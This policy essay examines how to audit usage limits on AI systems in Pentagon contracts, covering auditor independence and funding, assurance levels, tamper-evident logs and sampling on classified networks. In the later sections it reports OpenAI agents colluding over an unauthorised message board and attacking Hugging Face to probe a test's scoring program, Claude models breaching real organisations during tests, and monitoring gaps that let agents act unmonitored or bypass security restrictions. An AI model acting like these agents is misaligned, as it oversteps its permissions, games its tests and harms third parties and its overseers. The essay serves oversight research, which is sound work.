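The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a regulator, separate from the plants, that could shut them down. No body outside the Department now both receives regular audit findings on the usage limits and has a duty to act on them.

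### Delegated certification at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's own employees had done much of the work of certifying the aircraft, acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The FAA has used some form of this arrangement for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries use it too. They have sensible reasons for doing so. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the regulator has limited staff. The same reasons favour letting an AI provider check its own model.

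The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, describes how the arrangement failed. Boeing employees who represented the FAA sometimes raised safety concerns inside the company but did not tell the agency, because no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

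Boeing also withheld test results. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

A checker on a separate payroll can still be too close to the company it checks, and the FAA did not always act independently of Boeing. Its senior managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, including over the MAX's rudder cables. In a 2020 survey, 56 per cent of the FAA's aircraft certification staff said too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

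This is one case with several causes, and the account comes from one party's staff. Air travel also became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated some of this work, so self-checking does not always fail. Still, OpenAI's security-cleared engineers are in a similar position in one important way. They may see early signs of trouble, but nothing in the contract wording OpenAI has published requires them to report these to anyone outside the company and the Department. A duty to report suspected breaches to an outside body would be an improvement at little expense, with or without an audit.

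The FAA was not buying the aircraft and had no reason of its own to want an unsafe one, but the Department may want to do what a usage limit forbids. The crashes exposed the failure at Boeing, whereas a failure to catch improper searches could go unnoticed for years.

After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash within five months, the regulatory system was flawed. An audit of an AI contract could be just as falsely reassuring if it found compliance with a clause as loose as the ban on "unconstrained monitoring".

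*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, tries to limit this danger. It would grade each audit by how much confidence the audit can support, and have the findings lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held. This would help a careful reader, but a busy member of Congress may remember only that the Department passed.

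A shallow audit could be worse than no audit if it led Congress to stop asking questions. The auditor should therefore state prominently which records were unavailable, and should refuse to report compliance with any clause if no evidence could ever show a violation of it.

### Ways to choose and pay an auditor

AI companies and charities fund most outside assessment of AI today, according to Brundage and colleagues. They warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, auditing can turn into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. "Auditee pays" means that the organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor in this way.

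The proposal mainly concerns developers' claims about safety and security. A usage limit in a Pentagon contract is harder to audit independently because the auditor has to examine two organisations, and either might hire a friendly auditor.

| Who chooses and pays | Main attraction | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Easy to arrange | The provider looks for a lenient auditor |
| The Department | Can grant clearances and access | The Department picks the examiner of its own conduct |
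| A pooled fund, from a levy on AI contracts | No auditor depends on one client's fee | Whoever runs the fund can steer the work or starve it of money |
| A government body outside the Department | Public authority | Political pressure, dismissals or budget cuts |
| An insurer | Loses money if it misjudges a risk | The insurer ignores breaches that never lead to a claim |
| A charity | Needs no business from either party | The auditor may lean towards its funders' views |

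Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since insurers have a financial reason to measure risk accurately. That reason applies much less to secret surveillance than to a model that writes faulty code, where the insurer may have to pay for the damage. If an analyst improperly searches someone's location records and that person never finds out, nobody makes a claim, so the insurer has little reason to look for such searches.

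A pooled fund suits these contracts better. For example, a levy of 0.5 per cent on an agreement that reached its $200 million ceiling would raise $1 million. But Duflo and colleagues point out that central payment is not enough, because a plant that could choose its auditor would still shop for a favourable one. Somebody other than the Department and the provider therefore has to choose the auditor.

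An auditor with its own funding can still be dependent if it needs the goodwill of those it audits to gain access. Brundage and colleagues observe that assessors may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings because a developer can deny them access to its next model. The contract should therefore give the auditor a right of access. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, suggests one way to start. Governments could give bidders extra credit if outsiders can readily audit their systems, and write continuing duties into the contract. But her proposals mostly bind the manufacturer, and the Department would also have to open its own records for an auditor to check a usage limit.

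There may also be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessment of the most capable AI systems. METR, one of the best-known organisations in the field, has between 21 and 50 staff. Many of these people test models for dangerous capabilities and may know little about intelligence law, and few are likely to hold the necessary clearances. Random assignment would also offer less protection than it did in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only three auditors had clearances, for example, each company would soon know them all.

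The number of agreements is small too. A team of five for each of the seven companies on Military Times' list would require 35 people, and the first audits could cover only the surveillance limits on one network. Adequate fees may also attract more auditors. When the Gujarat scheme offered a fee that covered the work, more auditors applied than it could use. Recruiting will be slower where each new auditor needs a clearance, but a shortage is a good reason to start with a few audits rather than to have none.

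On this evidence, the best arrangement is probably one in which a body that answers to Congress assigns the auditor, a levy on the contracts pays for the audit, and a second team rechecks a sample of the work. Each assignment should last several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. They recommend no particular way of paying auditors, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. One of the few real tests of payment methods was in Gujarat, where the auditors measured smoke and waste water.

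### What an auditor cannot settle

Castro and Tillipman conclude that Congress should decide what the military may do with AI, and Tillipman would also give the courts a role. Castro argues that if contract pressure can remove one limit, people will treat every limit as negotiable. Allenhöfer is more hopeful about what governments can achieve through purchasing, but she also thinks only regulation can set durable and uniform standards.

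They are right about what is permitted. Congress can decide whether the Department should be free to buy Americans' location records, and an auditor can't. A statutory ban would also still apply if the Department changed suppliers.

But compliance with a law needs checking too. The FBI's improper Section 702 queries broke existing rules, and reviewers found them because they had a log of the queries. A ban on buying location data would work only if someone could see what the Department had bought and searched. Congress could set the limit and create the audit in the same law, specifying who appoints the auditor, who pays and which records the Department must hand over.

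Audits could also show Congress where the law is unclear. If an auditor repeatedly had to report cases as undecided, such as the one involving the six Americans' phones near a building overseas, Congress would have a specific question to answer.

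## Setting the depth and access of an independent audit

An auditor with no ties to the Department or the provider could still spend two weeks reading documents the provider had picked. The report might be honest, but Congress might learn very little from it. Whoever commissions an audit therefore has to settle beforehand how long it will last and which systems, records and people the auditor may examine.

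Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits of AI developers by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, is typically a few weeks of testing on one system. At AAL-4, inspectors watch the company continuously and assume that it may be trying to deceive them.

### The four levels

The levels differ most in access. With black-box access, an auditor sends requests to a model and reads its responses, much as a customer would. Grey-box access lets the auditor examine some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them examine all of them, including the weights.

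An AAL-1 audit covers a single system. The auditor gets black-box access to several versions of it, can switch the safety classifiers on and off, and receives a little internal information, such as an organisation chart and written statements about training. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit would not reveal a second system the company hadn't mentioned, or a written procedure that staff ignore.

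An AAL-2 audit takes months and also examines how the company is run. The auditor gets grey-box access, unredacted safety documents, and records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also reruns a sample of the company's internal tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers actually use. This can expose carelessness or a company that reported only its best results. An audit at this level could support a finding that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively hiding anything.

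The lead auditor at AAL-3 stays for several years, has white-box access to every model, and can examine any decision in the company. Automated monitoring detects changes that would invalidate an earlier finding. The auditor also tracks how the company uses its computing power, which makes large training runs hard to hide, and could report that no secret run had exceeded an agreed size. That conclusion depends on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to exploit any loophole still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

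AAL-4 is meant for a sceptic who suspects that the company would try to evade an agreed restriction. Several independently chosen teams inspect the company without warning, test its hardware for tampering, and use logs in which any later alteration can be detected. The teams could then report whether the company had kept to the restriction, even if it had tried hard to hide a breach. Countries want that standard of proof from arms control agreements, and AAL-4 was designed with a possible deal between the United States and China in mind.

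In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as "the peak of current practices in AI" and recommended it as a minimum for frontier developers generally. They wanted the most advanced companies to move to AAL-2 soon and thought this would be feasible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but guessed that they might become so in early 2027 and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

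Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The levy of 0.5 per cent on a $200 million agreement would raise $1 million, which would just about pay for an AAL-2 audit of the provider and leave nothing for examining the Department.

The scale is a proposal that has been tested in only a few early pilots. Some of its co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that assess AI models and would probably get more work if governments adopted it. The scale is still useful because an auditor who uses it has to state what they accepted without checking.

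### Whether a safeguard runs on every request

Suppose a provider claims that its surveillance classifier scored every request on the Department's network between January and June. An AAL-1 auditor might send 2,000 requests to a test copy of the system and find a score for each one. That would show the classifier runs on the test copy, but the Department may be using a different system.

An auditor may examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier one, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Their examples include versions built for one customer, which may have different guardrails, and models that run in a data centre the customer controls. An audit of the commercial Claude, for instance, would have supported few conclusions about Claude Gov.

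At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the number of requests logged at the network's entry point with the number of scores the classifier recorded. If the counts for March were 1,000,000 and 996,000, the auditor could see that 4,000 scores were missing without reading a single request. An engineer might explain that a contractor's platform sends its overnight jobs straight to the model, and that nobody had connected that route to the classifier. In that case, the provider's claim would be unintentionally false.

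Requests that bypassed both the entry point and the classifier would appear in neither count. An AAL-3 auditor could look for them by checking how much computing power the system had used. If the processors did 10 per cent more work than the logged requests needed, the provider would have to account for the difference. The auditor would also see the day anyone switched the classifier off. At AAL-4, the logs would show whether anyone had deleted entries.

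Even then, the auditor would have confirmed only that the classifier ran. A provider could set the threshold so high that the classifier flagged nothing, and the claim would still be true. A better claim would also include the threshold and the share of known bad requests that the classifier must catch.

From 21 July to 11 August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let AI agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

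The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. An auditor who could only send requests to a model would probably have missed the first flaw, because the monitoring might have worked correctly on every ordinary test request. The review lasted three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but its access was in some respects closer to AAL-2. For a claim about "every request", access to the code may be more useful than extra months of outside testing.

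The review shows that a capable company can have holes in its monitoring that outsiders find within weeks, but it covered OpenAI's internal systems and is not evidence of a gap on the Department's network. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so the findings they announced on 22 October described the system as it had been at least three months earlier.

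### The customer's half of the audit

The AALs grade audits of the developer, but the usage limits in the Pentagon's agreements mostly restrict the customer. An AAL-4 audit of OpenAI could establish that a classifier scored every request and that the company had hidden nothing. It would not establish whether an analyst who traced a phone had a permitted reason.

Brundage and colleagues include intentional misuse among the risks an audit should cover, but the audit would check whether the company guards against it. They also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements in defence. Those audits would give the Department more confidence in its suppliers but would not increase the public's confidence in the Department. At AAL-4, they expect that the government will probably have to take part, for reasons that include access to national security information.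 Government participation is sensible in an audit of a company, but awkward when the audit is meant to establish what the government itself did.

To cover how the model is used, the auditor must also work inside the Department, and needs more than access to its logs, tasking orders and legal approvals. A list of every office and contractor platform that can reach the model would let the auditor notice missing logs. The auditor, not the Department, should choose which requests to sample, and should interview analysts and lawyers without their superiors present.

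The auditor also needs a rule for refusals of access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, with a fair process for settling disagreements. The Department will often have a genuine security reason to withhold a record, but will sometimes claim one when it doesn't. Someone with the right clearance who does not report to the Secretary would have to judge whether the reason is genuine. Until that person decides, the auditor should count the affected requests as undetermined.

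The provider and Department halves of the audit should get separate grades. Suppose the auditor spends four months inside the provider and reaches AAL-2 there, but the Department supplies only written summaries of its approvals. The evidence from the Department would be no better than AAL-1. A finding that nobody misused the model depends on evidence from both halves, so it should get the lower grade. Putting "AAL-2" on the report's cover would mislead anyone who read no further.

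AAL-2 on both sides is a reasonable first aim. The Department would have to open a sample of its files, but the audit could begin without the technology required for AAL-3 and AAL-4. An audit at that level could find careless or routine breaches, but it would probably miss breaches by an office that set out to deceive the auditor.

### Audit rules in law

Governments have begun to require outside audits of AI developers, but not to check their contracts. Illinois was the first, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers of the largest models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within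 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the version Pritzker signed, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

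Critics doubted that Illinois could find suitable auditors. One legislator complained in committee that an early draft would let his next-door neighbour serve as one, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then clarified who could qualify, but Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. Her objection is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to interpreting a word like "intentionally" in a surveillance clause than to most of what the Illinois auditors will check.

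The Illinois audit won't reveal whether the Pentagon has kept to a usage limit. The Act deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A secret search of a million people's movements might not meet either threshold. The engrossed bill also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, which brings back the dispute over who decides what is lawful. Developers must publish restrictions that apply generally to a model's users, but not a term in one customer's contract. They may also redact published documents to protect national security.

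California's legislature has considered two other approaches. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been optional, and certified developers would have received some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have enrolled auditors with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by them. In July, DLA Piper (2026) identified the Illinois Act as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits, and noted that Virginia had ordered a study of a similar system. No state could use such a law to require access to the Department's own files, because the Constitution bars states from regulating federal operations.

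The European Union's AI Act has stronger powers behind it. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to using independent external evaluators. One exception is for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The European Commission can also examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can fine a company that refuses access. However, the Act exempts AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a version built only for the Pentagon.

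In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes independent audits, incident reports and other duties that vary with the developer's size. The auditors would be "independent verification organizations" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). DLA Piper reports that, under the June discussion draft that preceded the bill, the federal government would license these organisations and developers would hire them. Licensing would exclude obviously unqualified auditors, but a developer could still choose a lenient licensed firm.

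The bill's sponsors disagree about its next version. Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by 1 December. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, if Congress passed audit rules at least as strict as those in Illinois, the state could accept compliance with them in place of its own. Every version of the bill described so far places the audit duties on developers, so even one with no exemption for national security would leave the Department's conduct unexamined.

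### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended".

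That task is close to checking whether a classifier runs on every request, and on a generous reading it could include the classifiers on a classified network. But the accord names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also doesn't promise a public report. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary one-page document, which Trump called corporate "self-policing".

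None of the four promises mentions military customers, so there is no exemption for national security work and no commitment to include it. The six signatories are also a poor match for the Pentagon's suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection have agreed to supply classified networks but did not sign. Anthropic signed, although the Pentagon was by then finishing its move away from Claude.

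Trump had already set up a voluntary review by the government itself. Under an executive order he signed in June, developers may give agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a broader release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Because this review takes place before anyone has used the model, it can show what the model can do but not what the Department later did with it.

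### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go beyond the accord. In September Anthropic pledged to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet the standard proposed in an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

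METR looks more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected comments from security practitioners, who disagreed about how much six people could achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it but warned that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping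 up with the volume of internal documents. Krell is probably right about auditing a whole company, but six people could achieve much more if they had one narrow claim to check, such as whether a monitor covers every deployment.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a much lower standard.

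The table compares the arrangements that are law or under way.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor can see | What the public gets | Does any law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Summary and redacted report | Yes, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | Enough to evaluate the model | Summaries, where needed to manage a risk | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary |
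| White House accord | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | No promised report | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Findings, subject to some redactions | No |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Less than an employee sees, by Mowshowitz's account | A broad summary, in the summer pilot | No |

In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, CNA reports. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. Companies reasonably worry about secrets reaching rivals, particularly when METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But readers who don't know where the redactions are can't judge whether they removed a trade secret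 or the most serious finding.

Employee-level access is further limited for the Pentagon's agreements because most employees have no security clearance. An evaluator with that access would learn how the company built a classifier, and perhaps what the contract promised, but could not see the classified network where the classifier is supposed to run.

### What investigators added after the Hugging Face attack

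Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this deeper access using the example of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

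Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out that such testing could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in the argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and signed with OpenAI seven weeks later, but the timing of the attack supports its point.

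OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

Tom's Guide describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers. A company that responded only by locking away the answers might therefore see the same thing happen again.

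The investigators examined a known event. The victim had reported the attack, and OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely source, five weeks before METR published. The investigation gave the public an account that didn't come from the company responsible. But an improper search may leave no incident to investigate, so an auditor of a surveillance limit has to sample ordinary requests that nobody has complained about.

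METR could count the messages because a record of them survived. A log of only users' prompts would have shown very little of what happened in July.

The incident has also influenced the debate in Congress, where Representative Suhas Subramanyam has pressed for language on containing AI systems in the FRONTIER Act, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Containment matters for auditors as well as developers.

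### When a test reaches real companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Tom's Guide notes that the test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and METR has been investigating what went wrong.

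Anthropic later halted external cybersecurity evaluations, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone planning an audit, because a test meant to make a system safer can harm third parties, and the company may then have to suspend outside testing just when the public most wants it.

An auditor checking a usage limit would mostly read logs, which is much less dangerous than asking a model to attack a computer. Rerunning a request to see what an agent did is riskier. Suppose the original agent searched a database of Americans' phone locations and then queried two other systems. A rerun with live connections will search the same people's records again, and it may take a step the first agent didn't. The auditor should use a copy of the system with invented data and no outside connections, and someone other than the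 person who built the copy should test whether it is isolated.

The auditor's files need protection too. A list of suspicious requests would contain the names of people analysts had searched for and clues to what the Department was investigating. A foreign intelligence service would want it, and a leak would harm the people the limit exists to protect. In the OpenAI pilot, the company escorted the METR and Redwood researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. An auditor of the Department would need at least that much security, but the Department should not be able to read the auditor's notes on those devices. If it could, it would learn which requests the auditor found suspicious before the auditor had finished asking about them.

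## Auditing on a classified network

An auditor checking a limit on surveillance needs the same prompts, answers and legal approvals on a classified network as anywhere else. Secrecy rules restrict who may read them and where, and what the reader may repeat afterwards.

### How classification affects the evidence

The Department keeps secret and top secret work on networks with no open connection to the internet. Staff bring in software and data through approved transfers, and an auditor's analysis tools would have to enter the same way. This separation also delays updates, so a provider might fix its public classifier in March but not get the fix onto the classified network until May.

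A security clearance makes someone eligible to see information up to a certain level, but it doesn't give them access to everything at that level. They must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information agrees that their job requires it. An office under audit could therefore withhold its logs from an auditor with a Top Secret clearance by deciding that the auditor didn't need them.

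Compartmented programmes limit access further, to people on a list. The Department does not publicly acknowledge some of these programmes, and an auditor who doesn't know that a programme exists can't ask for its logs.

The Department, or a cloud operator working for it, probably holds most of the logs, since the prompts are classified. If records were deleted, an auditor could not tell from the missing records alone whether the Department was hiding a breach of the agreement or had a legitimate reason, such as limiting the damage if a spy got in.

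### Why a public test may describe a different model

Anyone can test the public version of ChatGPT, but the military may be using a different version. When OpenAI joined GenAI.mil, the Department's unclassified platform, the agreement lifted many of the usual restrictions on use but kept some safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which cites Reuters. Vincent calls the platform's newer models "government-tuned" and reports that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces. A test on GenAI.mil might therefore be a poor guide to how models behave on a classified network.

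Suppose a researcher asks the public model 200 times to trace a named American, and it refuses 196 times. The Department's version might refuse only 120 times because the provider tuned it for intelligence work, or because its standing instructions describe every user as an authorised analyst. It might also have access to a location database that the public model lacks, which would make each answer far more harmful.

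The model can also change during the audit. In September Emil Michael said that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, and that its users had already compared newer versions of ChatGPT with xAI's Grok. An audit of Maven for all of 2026 would have to cover several models, each with its own safeguards.

### The audit in order

An audit inside the network would have eight steps:

1. Define the systems and the period.
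2. Clear the auditors.
3. Establish which model and safeguards are running.
4. Secure complete logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.
5. Run a test set fixed in advance.
6. Sample real use.
7. Interview users.
8. Pass the findings through release review.

The auditor begins with a list of every network, platform and office that can reach the model. The list may be incomplete, and the cloud operator's bills might reveal an omission. If the bills cover 1,000,000 requests and the listed offices made 900,000, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 100,000. The auditor should choose the period to audit after it has ended, so that nobody can behave better just for that period. This only works if the contract already requires the Department to keep the logs.

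Auditors can wait months for a security clearance, and the government decides who gets one. It could delay the clearance of an auditor it disliked without refusing it. To detect this, the body that appoints the auditors should record the date of each application and decision, and compare the waiting times with those of contractors doing similar work. A standing pool of cleared auditors would avoid most of the delay. The contract or a law should establish their need to know, because otherwise each office could decide whether to admit them.

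### Checking the model and its safeguards

The auditor can check which model is running by using a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. The provider would calculate a hash of the model's weights on delivery and give it to the auditor, who would calculate it again inside the network. If the two hashes differ, someone may have swapped the model, or the provider may have sent an authorised update. The record of updates should show which happened.

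The classifier, its threshold and the model's standing instructions need hashes too. OpenAI says it updates its classifiers, so the auditor should expect several versions within six months and find out when each one ran.

Questioning the model is a weaker way to identify it. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing tests of this kind either accuse honest providers after authorised changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that statistical tests of a model's answers also need the original weights for comparison. Without them, a tester can only tell whether the model has changed since the last test. A cleared auditor has an advantage here over an ordinary customer, because the provider could supply a reference copy for use inside the network.

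### Logs that reveal tampering

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes entry 4,000, entry 4,001 no longer matches the entry before it. Someone who controlled the whole log could still rewrite everything after the deletion. To make this detectable, the system should send the latest hash every day to a body outside the Department, such as the Government Accountability Office. The hash reveals nothing about the prompts, but a rewritten log would no longer match it.

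This method can't detect a request that was never logged. The auditor therefore also needs an independent count of requests from the cloud operator, and records of both what the user typed and the steps an AI agent took.

### Testing the safeguards inside the network

The auditor uses a test set to check whether the safeguards work in the form the Department uses. The set might contain 250 requests that the contract prohibits and 250 similar ones that it permits. Lawyers would agree on the right answer to each beforehand. The auditor should deposit a hash of the set before the test begins, so that anyone who later sees the questions can confirm that the auditor didn't drop any with inconvenient results.

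The questions must stay secret until the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a provider that recognises published test prompts and routes them to the genuine model while serving other customers a substitute. The paper's method draws new questions for each audit to prevent this.

A network could also treat the auditor's account differently from everyone else's. The auditor should run some of the test requests through ordinary analysts' accounts, using invented data. If the model refuses 95 per cent of the prohibited requests from the auditor's account but 60 per cent from the analysts' accounts, the auditor's account isn't representative.

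### How many real requests to read

The auditor then has to look at what people asked. In the illustrative month, 100 of the 1,000,000 requests are prohibited. If the auditor draws *n* requests at random, each prohibited request has an *n*/1,000,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance of missing all 100 is therefore about (1 − *n*/1,000,000)^100.

| Requests read | Chance of drawing at least one prohibited request | Time at ten minutes each |
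|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26% | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 1,670 hours |
| 30,000 | 95% | 5,000 hours |

Reading a sample of 30,000 requests from one month would take five people about six months and might turn up only one violation. That result would be consistent with anywhere from one to about 190 violations in the whole month.

A sample of 3,000 would miss all 100 about three times in four. As in the earlier surveillance test, an auditor who found none could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the total was no more than about 1,000, ten times the real number.

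These figures hold only if the log is complete. If the 100 requests bypassed it, the auditor could read every logged request and find none of them.

They also depend on reviewers recognising every violation they read. If reviewers recognise only half, the auditor needs to review about 60,000 requests for the same 95 per cent chance. The auditor can measure the share they recognise by mixing invented violations into the sample and counting how many they catch. The invented cases should include supporting paperwork, such as tasking orders.

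In risk-based sampling, the auditor concentrates on the kinds of requests where violations are more likely. Suppose 20,000 of the requests used purchased data about people, including 80 of the 100 prohibited requests. The auditor would need to read only about 750 of those 20,000 for a 95 per cent chance of drawing a violation, which would take 125 hours instead of 5,000.

The reduction in sample size depends on the auditor's guess about where to look. The other 20 violations are scattered among 980,000 requests, and finding even one of them with the same confidence would take a random sample of about 136,000. A result from the risky group doesn't describe the rest. The auditor should add a random sample of perhaps 3,000 from the other requests, report the two results separately, and keep the selection rule secret so that users can't avoid it.

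The auditor should also sample individual requests rather than whole accounts. If one of 2,000 accounts made all 100 prohibited requests, an auditor who picked accounts at random would have to read all the requests from 1,900 accounts to have a 95 per cent chance of including the one that broke the rules. Once the auditor finds a violation, however, the rest of that account's history is the best place to look for more.

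### Interviews and release review

Interviews can reveal activity that isn't in the logs. An analyst might mention that colleagues use a different tool when the model refuses, or that a supervisor asks for certain searches by phone. Superiors may coach interviewees, so the auditor should choose them from the log and give managers little notice. Signs of coaching could include several analysts using the same unusual phrases, or accounts that conflict with the times in the log.

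Before an audit report leaves the network, officials must check it for classified information. They have good reason to remove a target's name or the location of a database, but they could also remove an embarrassing conclusion. The executive order on classification forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, but the officials applying that rule may work for the organisation the report would embarrass.

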